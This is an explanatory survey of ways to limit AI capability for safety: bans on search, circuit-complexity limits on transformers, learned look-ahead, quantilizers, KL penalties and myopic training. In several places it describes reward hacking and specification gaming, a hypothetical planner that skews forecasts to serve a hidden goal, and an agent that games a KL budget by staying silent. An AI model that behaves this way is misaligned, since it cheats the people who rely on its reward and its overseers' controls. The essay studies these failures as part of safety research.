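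The strongest recent networks also began by imitating search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* ranks Chessformer, a transformer design that Leela's developers trained to reproduce the choices of a tree search, first among searchless players. The paper then describes training the network further on games played without search, rewarding it only for results. *Chessformer* (2026) reports on a version with 191 million parameters, fewer than DeepMind's largest. Leela's developers also combined it with search, and the combination won several elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish. A better network therefore improves both the searchless player and the searching player it is compared with.

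Ratings from different tests do not combine into a reliable ranking. *CHSM8* (2026) tested DeepMind's three networks against Stockfish and rated the 136-million-parameter network at 2584 and the 270-million-parameter network at 2505, although the larger one had done better in DeepMind's tournament. The paper also describes another recent model that gained about 310 points by running its own search but took around 30 times as long per move.

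### How much fits into one pass

A chessboard has only 64 squares, so a large enough network could store the best move for every position. A theorem could therefore show that the gap between playing chess with and without search is fundamental only if it limited the size of the network. Limits on what a network can compute in a single pass become provable when the input can grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed.

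Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each one ends up after a list of *n* instructions for rearranging them. A person would follow the instructions one at a time. A parallel computer could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, reducing 1,024 instructions to 512, then 256, and so on, until one was left after 10 rounds. A million instructions would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly with *n*, but a long enough list still needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

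Theorists compare such a network with circuits to establish exactly what it cannot do. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of *n*. Each gate may take any number of inputs and can compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of *n*, but its AND and OR gates take only two inputs each. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, which shows that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

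The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, even if each instruction must be one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which is widely believed but unproved, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. The same is true of any problem at least as hard, including computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. If we assume only that TC⁰ differs from P, one pass still can't solve the circuit problem but might solve the cup problem.

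Neither assumption is known to follow from P ≠ NP, and the recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle them. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Confidence in such assumptions can also change quickly. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

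Some capability losses can be proved unconditionally. If the precision of a transformer's numbers stays constant as inputs grow, a single pass cannot even solve every problem in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists results that place such models in AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

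Transformers may be more limited than the theorems show. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) records a conjecture that transformers with logarithmic precision cannot solve even some problems in TC⁰. Much less is known about transformers with unlimited precision, although *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) proves that they too have some limits.

### Writing the intermediate steps down

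A transformer can get past the limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as language models do when they reason in text before answering. In the cup example, it could write down the arrangement after each instruction. Each written step gives it another pass through all its layers.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. If a standard model of a computer can solve a problem in *t* steps, where *t* is at least the input length *n*, some transformer can solve it with a number of written steps proportional to *t*. Conversely, the computer can reproduce *r* written steps in roughly *r*² + *n*² steps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the model stays inside TC⁰. If it may grow as any fixed power of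 *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The second bound is also enough to prove that answering in one pass loses some capability. A computer can reproduce a single pass of a fixed transformer in roughly *n*² steps, but some problems that take *n*³ steps are known to be unsolvable in close to *n*². So no fixed transformer can solve those problems in one pass, whether or not TC⁰ equals NC¹. A developer could avoid this limit by widening the network for longer inputs, but the conditional limit would still apply if the number of layers stayed fixed.

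Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, also without relying on an unproved assumption, that there is no point at which writing more steps stops helping. For example, transformers that write on the order of *n*^1.01 steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve with on the order of *n*. These problems are artificial, but the theorem shows that no fixed allowance of this kind is enough for every problem.

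He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models trained to write the running result solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the written steps before the answer. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed, which closely matches the theory.

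They also erased the written reasoning of open language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. A ban might reduce accuracy by less, because these models had learned to rely on written reasoning. Nobody knows how well a model trained from the start to answer in one pass could do on these problems.

A developer who bans explicit search but allows long written reasoning still allows search in another form. A tree search is an ordinary computation, so a transformer with enough written steps can carry it out in text. An overseer may be able to read that text, but He and colleagues point out that their theorems do not require the text to be readable or to give the true reasons for the answer.

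### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may look ahead internally even when it writes nothing. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. The study uses puzzles with one best line of play that would be hard to find without considering future moves.

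In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's internal numbers for a single square with numbers computed from a different position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large for squares that pieces would reach later in the best line. They also found parts of the network that carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. They then trained a simple probe, a small program that reads the network's internal numbers, to predict the best move two turns ahead. The probe was right 92 percent of the time on positions where the network found a single best line.

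The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses. The replacements are stronger evidence because they changed which move the network preferred, but they do not show that it compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers several lines of play and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead, so finding a look-ahead mechanism does not establish that it controls the final choice.

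*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence from an agent trained on Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. The agent was model-free, meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for planning.

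Bush and colleagues trained probes to read planning-related concepts from the agent's internal numbers and used them to follow a plan as it formed. Altering the plan inside the network changed the agent's behaviour. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. The agent's planning procedure strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the current situation and backward from the goal until the two searches meet.

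Training can therefore create something very like a search in a system that wasn't designed to have one. A developer could make this harder by using fewer layers. Ruoss and colleagues tested chess networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Networks with 16 layers solved 81 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 55 percent for two layers and 41 percent for four. Using fewer layers would thus make the networks much weaker, although these figures don't show how much of the difference came from look-ahead.

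None of these experiments found a malign goal. As far as anyone can tell, the chess network looks for good moves and the Sokoban agent tries to solve the puzzle, as their developers intended. But the electricity company's planner could use the same kind of mechanism. A ban on explicit search would not exclude that mechanism, so it would reduce capability without guaranteeing that the remaining systems are benign.

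### What an agent's choices reveal about the world

A stricter developer might try to rule out the planner's model of the world, since without one the planner could not predict which forecast would increase gas purchases. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that this restriction unavoidably limits what an agent can do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an accurate model of the environment can be recovered from any agent that is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. The theorem covers environments that the agent can observe completely and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can be imperfect, but how far it falls short of the best possible performance must be limited.

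An agent's choices can reveal such a model. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time. An observer tells an agent to press a red or a blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. The agent succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent presses blue if *k* is 50 and red if *k* is 90. By trying every value of *k*, the observer finds that the agent switches at 70, which places the probability between about 0.694 and 0.704. With only 10 pulls, the agent would switch at 7, and the probability could be between about 0.65 and 0.74. The observer therefore gets a more accurate model from longer goals, and a less accurate one if the agent sometimes makes the worse choice near the switch.

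*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate. The paper also shows that goals combining just two subgoals, like those in the lever example, are enough.

An agent that optimizes only immediate results doesn't have to contain such a model. If one lever opens the door 70 percent of the time and another 20 percent, the agent only has to rank the first higher. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 90 and 50 percent, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which pair is correct.

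Under the theorem's assumptions, forbidding a recoverable world model prevents a system from being reliably good at a wide range of long goals, whether or not P ≠ NP or any similar conjecture holds. But a system can have a world model without having a malign goal. A weather forecaster, for example, needs a model of the atmosphere but has no reason to want rain. The theorem limits only one restricted class of systems, and benign systems outside that class may contain models as accurate as the planner's.

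The theorem also doesn't show that a capable agent must search. Gleave's look-up table could list the right button for every goal and every *k*, and the observer would recover the same 70 percent from it, although the table doesn't compare options or pursue a goal. The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, whatever mechanism produces them. For the same reason, an agent that optimizes only immediate results isn't guaranteed to lack a model of the world. It can do its job without one, but training may still give it one.

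## Sampling good actions instead of taking the best one

Banning explicit search weakens a system, and training may build a similar search inside it anyway. A developer can instead keep the search and change how the system uses the results. Christiano's benchmark carries out the plan with the highest score, but it could choose at random among plans that score well and that a trusted person might have proposed.

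### Why the highest score is the most exposed to error

Suppose a system scores a million possible plans. It scores all but one correctly, between 0 and 100. The remaining plan is a disaster worth −100, but a flaw in the scoring gives it 150. A system that takes the highest-scoring plan will always pick the disaster, even though the average error over all the plans is only 0.00025 points and a random choice would pick it about once in a million tries.

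A score can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which everything people value uses up limited resources. A system that maximizes an incomplete score then pushes every feature missing from the score to its minimum. In one example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, but the score counts only happiness. A world that starts with 3 units of each ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so its total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it had started with 2 units of each, the total would have risen slightly, so maximizing an incomplete score isn't always harmful.

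### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using the probability that a human would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total base probability, and samples one of them in proportion to their base probabilities.

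For example, suppose a person would take actions A, B, C and D with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent, and D has the highest score, followed by C, B and A. If *q* is 0.2, the quantilizer keeps only D and C, and takes D 25 percent of the time and C 75 percent. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person. When *q* is close to zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the person might take.

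The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's probability, and *c*(*a*) any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer gives each action it keeps a probability of *D*(*a*)/*q*, except that the last one may get less because only part of it fits into the fraction. It gives all other actions zero. Therefore *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

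Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The expected cost is thus at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

With a million equally likely actions and *q* = 1/1,000, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1,000 actions, so it takes the best one once in 1,000 runs on average. If the base distribution has an expected harm of one in a million, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most one in a thousand. In the example with the flawed score, it would cause the disaster once in 1,000 runs on average instead of every time.

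The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose them. Suppose the electricity company uses its human forecaster's habits as the base distribution and unknowingly lets the planner do the scoring. If the forecaster would issue a ruinous forecast on one day in a million, the planner can raise that to at most one day in a thousand. MIRI adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a newly built maximizer if doing so is very improbable under the base distribution.

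### What a smaller fraction gains and risks

The table shows how *q* affects a system with a million equally likely actions whose scores follow a normal distribution. Average scores are in standard deviations above the base distribution's average. The last column assumes a base harm of one in a million.

| *q* | Chance of taking the best action | Average score | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
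| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | Certain | 4.9 | 1 |

Going from the third row to the last raises the average score by less than half but multiplies the permitted harm by a thousand. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that with normally distributed rewards, no method of choosing among *N* samples can gain more than √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations on average. This limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand samples and 5.3 for a million. In such cases, a cautious developer gives up fairly little reward.

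The loss is much larger if one action is far better than the rest. Suppose one of the million actions is worth a million units and the others are worth one each. A maximizer with correct scores earns a million, while a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 earns about 1,001 on average. This quantilizer makes any action at most 1,000 times as likely as the base distribution does, so it also rarely carries out plans that people would hardly ever think of. If the base distribution produces a brilliant plan once in a trillion tries, the quantilizer carries it out at most once in a billion.

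### When the guarantee fails

The bound on harm becomes a bound on overall performance only under a further assumption. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the score and a hidden part that the score misses. If hidden losses can be arbitrarily large but hidden gains are limited, quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains aren't, either pure imitation or pure maximization gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

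But hidden benefits in the base distribution can mask hidden harms. Suppose that each action in the top tenth has a hidden harm of 900, and every other action has a hidden benefit of 100. These cancel out on average, so the person's behaviour looks harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/10 takes only actions from the top tenth, so it causes a hidden harm of 900 every time.

MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions are another weakness. If a system quantilizes separately at each of six steps with *q* = 1/10, it can make a harmful sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A developer could avoid this by having the system sample a complete plan at the start, but whole plans are much harder to generate and score than single actions.

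Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games with deliberately misleading scores. One game rewarded a car for being far to the right, although the real aim was to reach the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third, video pinball, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human recordings.

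Quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at *q* = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these, pinball, was the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Selection also leaves less data to learn from. The top 1 percent of the 3,835 hopping recordings is about 38, and the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings would be only 4.

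### The penalty used in language-model training

Developers of language models commonly use a related but looser restriction. They start with a base model trained to predict text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model π and a base model π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

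summed over all outputs *y*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer that keeps exactly a fraction *q* has a KL divergence of ln(1/*q*), so *q* = 1/1,000 corresponds to about 6.9 nats.

Training aims to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

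This limits the average drift, but not how much more likely a single output can become. Suppose the base model gives an ordinary reply with probability 99.9 percent and a strange one with probability 0.1 percent, and a flawed reward function scores them 1 and 10. The strange reply's probability rises to 2 percent with β at 3, and to 89 percent with β at 1. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/10 could not raise it above 1 percent, no matter how high the score.

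Best-of-*N* sampling comes closer to quantilization. The system draws *N* outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an output only if it draws it, so an output's probability rises at most *N*-fold. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 5.9 nats for a thousand samples. The method also takes a lot of computing time, since the system must generate and score all thousand outputs to use one.

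### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty protects against a flawed reward depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

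Suppose the error in an output's measured reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*² under the base model. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one of every million outputs. A model that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time, and otherwise copies the base model, raises its average reward by about 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces outputs with errors above a million, it gets the same gain by doing so once in 100,000 outputs, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. Its average measured reward is then much higher than the base model's, even though it is almost never more useful.

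If true value has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly proves that the effect of optimizing a flawed measure depends critically on the tail of its error.

Heavy-tailed error also affects quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues considered systems that, like quantilizers, condition on the score exceeding a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base distribution, because nearly all the top scores come from errors. Beyond some point, lowering *q* therefore makes the system less useful while also increasing the permitted harm.

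To see whether current rewards have this problem, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's outputs. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A targeted search found an input that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but using it 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, these were small and medium-sized models, and the researchers noted that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. Even for heavy-tailed errors, the theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them.

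*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability more severely than the KL divergence because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm. In the example with errors above 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, and it stays there when the model switches to errors above a million. At least for errors with this distribution, the model can no longer make the penalty vanish by switching to larger errors, as it could with KL.

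*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary best-of-*N* is optimal if the aim is to win comparisons with other outputs and the developer chooses *N* well. But too large an *N* can still lead to reward hacking, and choosing the right *N* requires some knowledge of true value. The paper proposes a regularized version that is also optimal and does not get worse as *N* grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a method that draws a random number of samples. The method comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence without the difficult calculation that the exact optimum requires.

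### Staying close to an imitation of a person

All these methods measure drift from a base distribution, but the developer usually has only a model that imitates the person whose behaviour they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the model gives pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button.

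An imitator that weighs many hypotheses, as Solomonoff induction does, can't rule out that a person will act differently in a new situation. For every policy that might describe the person, it also considers one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then searches for actions that maximize the agent's reward. If describing this switch takes 100 extra bits, the altered policy has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the original, and no past observation can distinguish the two. An agent trained for reward can wait for the event and then follow the altered policy. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, however long it follows that policy.

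A tight enough limit on total KL divergence would prevent this, but it would also leave little room for improvement. More training data barely helps, because, as Cohen and colleagues prove, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base model. With a total budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the reward function gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the drift from the base model occurred in the first few replies, because once silence became a pattern, Mixtral predicted more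 of it.

With 10 nats, the agent was only partly successful at this, but it still used nearly all its budget trying. That budget allows behaviour that has about a one in 22,000 chance under the base model, and the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher this silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89 percent with the 20-nat agent. The experiment showed that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its base model does not rate as extremely unlikely. The silence was harmless, though, and the experiment did not show that the best-rewarded policies are generally simple.

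The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed as the base model. As long as the true policy stays among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any limit on drift from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on drift from the person. However, the agent must sometimes ask for help, and nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance", but they offer no way to reach the highest levels.

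### What a better base distribution can recover

For a fixed base distribution, a quantilizer loses only as much capability as its limit on expected harm requires. Suppose a developer knows nothing about the possible harms except that they are never negative, and requires expected harm to be at most 1/*q* times the base level. Then no action may become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, because all the harm might come from that action. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score under this cap by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. More computing power cannot improve on that score, and the result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

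Changing the base distribution can narrow the gap. If ordinary employees would propose a certain plan once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 carries it out at most once in a million. If a team of experts would propose it once in 10,000 tries, the limit rises to one in ten. But the experts may also be more likely to propose plans with subtle dangers, so the developer has to check that the base harm hasn't risen. Knowing more about the harms also helps, because the developer can remove recognizably dangerous plans and use a smaller *q* for the rest.

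Sampling works when generating and scoring thousands of candidates takes little compute, but a reply in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

The bound covers only harm from the actions the quantilizer selects, not anything an internal optimizer might do while the system is generating and scoring candidates, such as exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs it. The bound also helps little if the base distribution contains an adversary. Suppose one in a thousand of a base model's proposals comes from something like the planner and is designed to get the highest score. With *q* = 1/1,000, the quantilizer may keep only those proposals and carry out one of them every time without violating its bound.

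## Training each position of a network only for its own prediction

Myopic training restricts what a network computes, whereas a quantilizer restricts only which outputs the system may choose. In myopic training, the learning algorithm adjusts each step only to improve that step's own result, not to help later steps. Hubinger's agent in the grid gained from cooperating only because its goal lasted beyond the next parameter update, and one might hope that myopic training would not produce such lasting goals. The effect on capability is fairly easy to measure in language models, because they write text in many small steps and ordinary training rewards each step for helping later ones.

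### How work done at one token helps at another

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers in every layer and uses the final layer's list to predict the next token. Computations at later tokens can also use these lists through a mechanism called attention.

In the sentence "The shop sold 3 crates of 12 eggs, so it sold 36 in all", the model has to predict a comma at "eggs". The product of 3 and 12 doesn't help it predict the comma, but if the model computes the product at "eggs", it can look up the answer when it has to predict "36".

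The loss for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that working out the product at "eggs" lowers the loss for "36" by 0.5 but raises the loss for the comma by 0.01, because it uses capacity that could have helped predict the comma. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss, so it favours working out the product there. Myopic training discourages it because only the comma's loss counts at that position.

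In symbols, let ℓᵢ be the loss for the prediction at token *i*, and θᵢ the parameters as the network uses them at that token. Ordinary training adjusts θᵢ according to

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …

Myopic training keeps only the first term. Later tokens still read the earlier lists of numbers, but training treats those lists as fixed.

Researchers had already found that they could often predict tokens several places ahead from a model's internal activations. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something for use in later predictions, even though it is useless for the current one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever helps most with the current prediction also happens to help later. For example, recognizing that a text is about groceries helps the model predict "eggs"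 and still helps ten words later.

Wu and his co-authors defined the myopia gap as the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same architecture can reach on the same data. If breadcrumbs were the whole explanation, the gap would be close to zero. Experimenters can only estimate it by comparing trained models. Wu and his co-authors also proved that myopic training converges to a myopic model, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped valley, which is not true of real networks.

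### Tasks that need preparation

To check that pre-caching can happen, Wu and colleagues designed a task that rewards it. The model reads 64 random numbers, each with a switch that is on with probability *p*. The correct output is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten preceding numbers *x* when it is on.

A two-layer network can do this if its first layer computes the sine of each number as it arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current output. The second layer then only has to add up ten sines. Without this step, the second layer must compute all ten sines from the raw numbers, which is much harder with the same number of parameters.

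The table gives the loss divided by *p*. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The best myopic result is thus only 23 percent better than always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary models computed the sines in advance. They did so even when the switch was on 1 percent of the time and about 90 percent of the sines were never needed.

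Multiplication shows a similar pattern. After training on 10 million examples, an ordinary model multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a myopic model. Wu and colleagues also trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. When they increased the padded length from five digits to ten, the ordinary model's accuracy on the hardest products rose to 99 percent, probably because it used the extra positions for computation. The myopic model's accuracy on the same products fell from 39 to 5 percent.

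*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes an even simpler failure. The model reads ten random letters and must then name the letter that most often followed an A. A two-layer transformer can do this by marking every letter that comes after an A in the first layer and counting the marked letters in the second. But the marks don't help predict the random letters, so myopic training doesn't train the first layer to make them. Ordinary models got 99 percent of the first answers right, compared with 76 percent for myopic ones.

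### The gap in ordinary text

Natural language might need less preparation than these tasks. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The last column shows perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

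| Model | What it reads from earlier tokens | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own numbers, which training rewards it for preparing | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | Its own numbers, without that reward | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Local myopic | Numbers supplied by the finished ordinary model | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| Bigram baseline | Nothing | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, or about 13 percent higher perplexity. Reading earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 compared with the bigram baseline, and the myopic model still gets 94 percent of that improvement. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the benefit of reading earlier tokens for a model of this size.

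The local myopic model shows how much preparing for later tokens interferes with predicting the next one. It can use all its capacity to predict the next token because another model has done the preparation, but its loss is only 0.02 lower than that of an ordinarily trained model.

The gap may be larger in longer texts than in these short passages. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to draw on, but quickly fell behind.

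Wu and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap grew with model size. But all these models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, because there was too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The measured gap could therefore be too small, if the myopic versions kept useful preparation from their earlier training, or too large, if they didn't have time to adjust to the new method. This makes the growth weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result, and even the largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones.

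A newer measurement doesn't fit a simple trend with model size. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models from scratch on simple children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Myopic training therefore more than doubled the perplexity, even though these models are much smaller than GPT-2. They were trained for only 1,000 steps, so some of the difference may come from slower learning. The texts also differ too much to treat both results as part of one trend. Myopic training did not noticeably harm the models' handling of simple syntax, such as parts of speech.

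A stronger baseline than the ordinary transformer is possible, because the ordinary transformer's numbers at each token have to serve both the current prediction and later ones. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) used separate positions for these two purposes. They added an extra position after every token to make the prediction, and let distant later tokens attend only to the original position. This reduced the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion.

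Much of that gain came from extra computation, which made each training step take up to twice as long. The improvement over a model with the same extra computation but no separation was about 0.02 at every size. Even so, the new design matched an ordinary transformer after about half as much training data. The capability gap of a myopic GPT-2 would be somewhat larger than 0.12 if it were measured against this stronger unrestricted design.

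### Where ordinary training fails to teach planning

Ordinary training lets later predictions shape earlier computation, but this doesn't always teach a model to look ahead. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a small puzzle in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and the end of one path, and must write out that path from the centre. Tracing the path backward from its end is easy because each node on it has only one predecessor, but the model must do this before it can get the first step right.

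During training, the model always sees the correct answer up to the current token. After the first step, each node has only one onward connection, so the model can find the next node by looking up that connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing about planning from the later steps.

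That leaves only the first step to learn from. Suppose the correct method combines five operations, and the model has ten options for each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations predicts the first step, and getting four operations right is no better than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions like these, the time needed to learn the method grows exponentially with the number of operations.

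In their experiments, networks trained on 200,000 examples fitted the training data perfectly but guessed the first step on new puzzles. They were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth with five. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model wrote the path from its end to the centre, even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. The failure therefore came from the training method, since the networks were capable of solving the puzzle.

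They also tried hiding the correct answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but the task was usually too hard for the model to learn. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) describes another method that solves the task reliably by training a model to predict tokens from context on either side.

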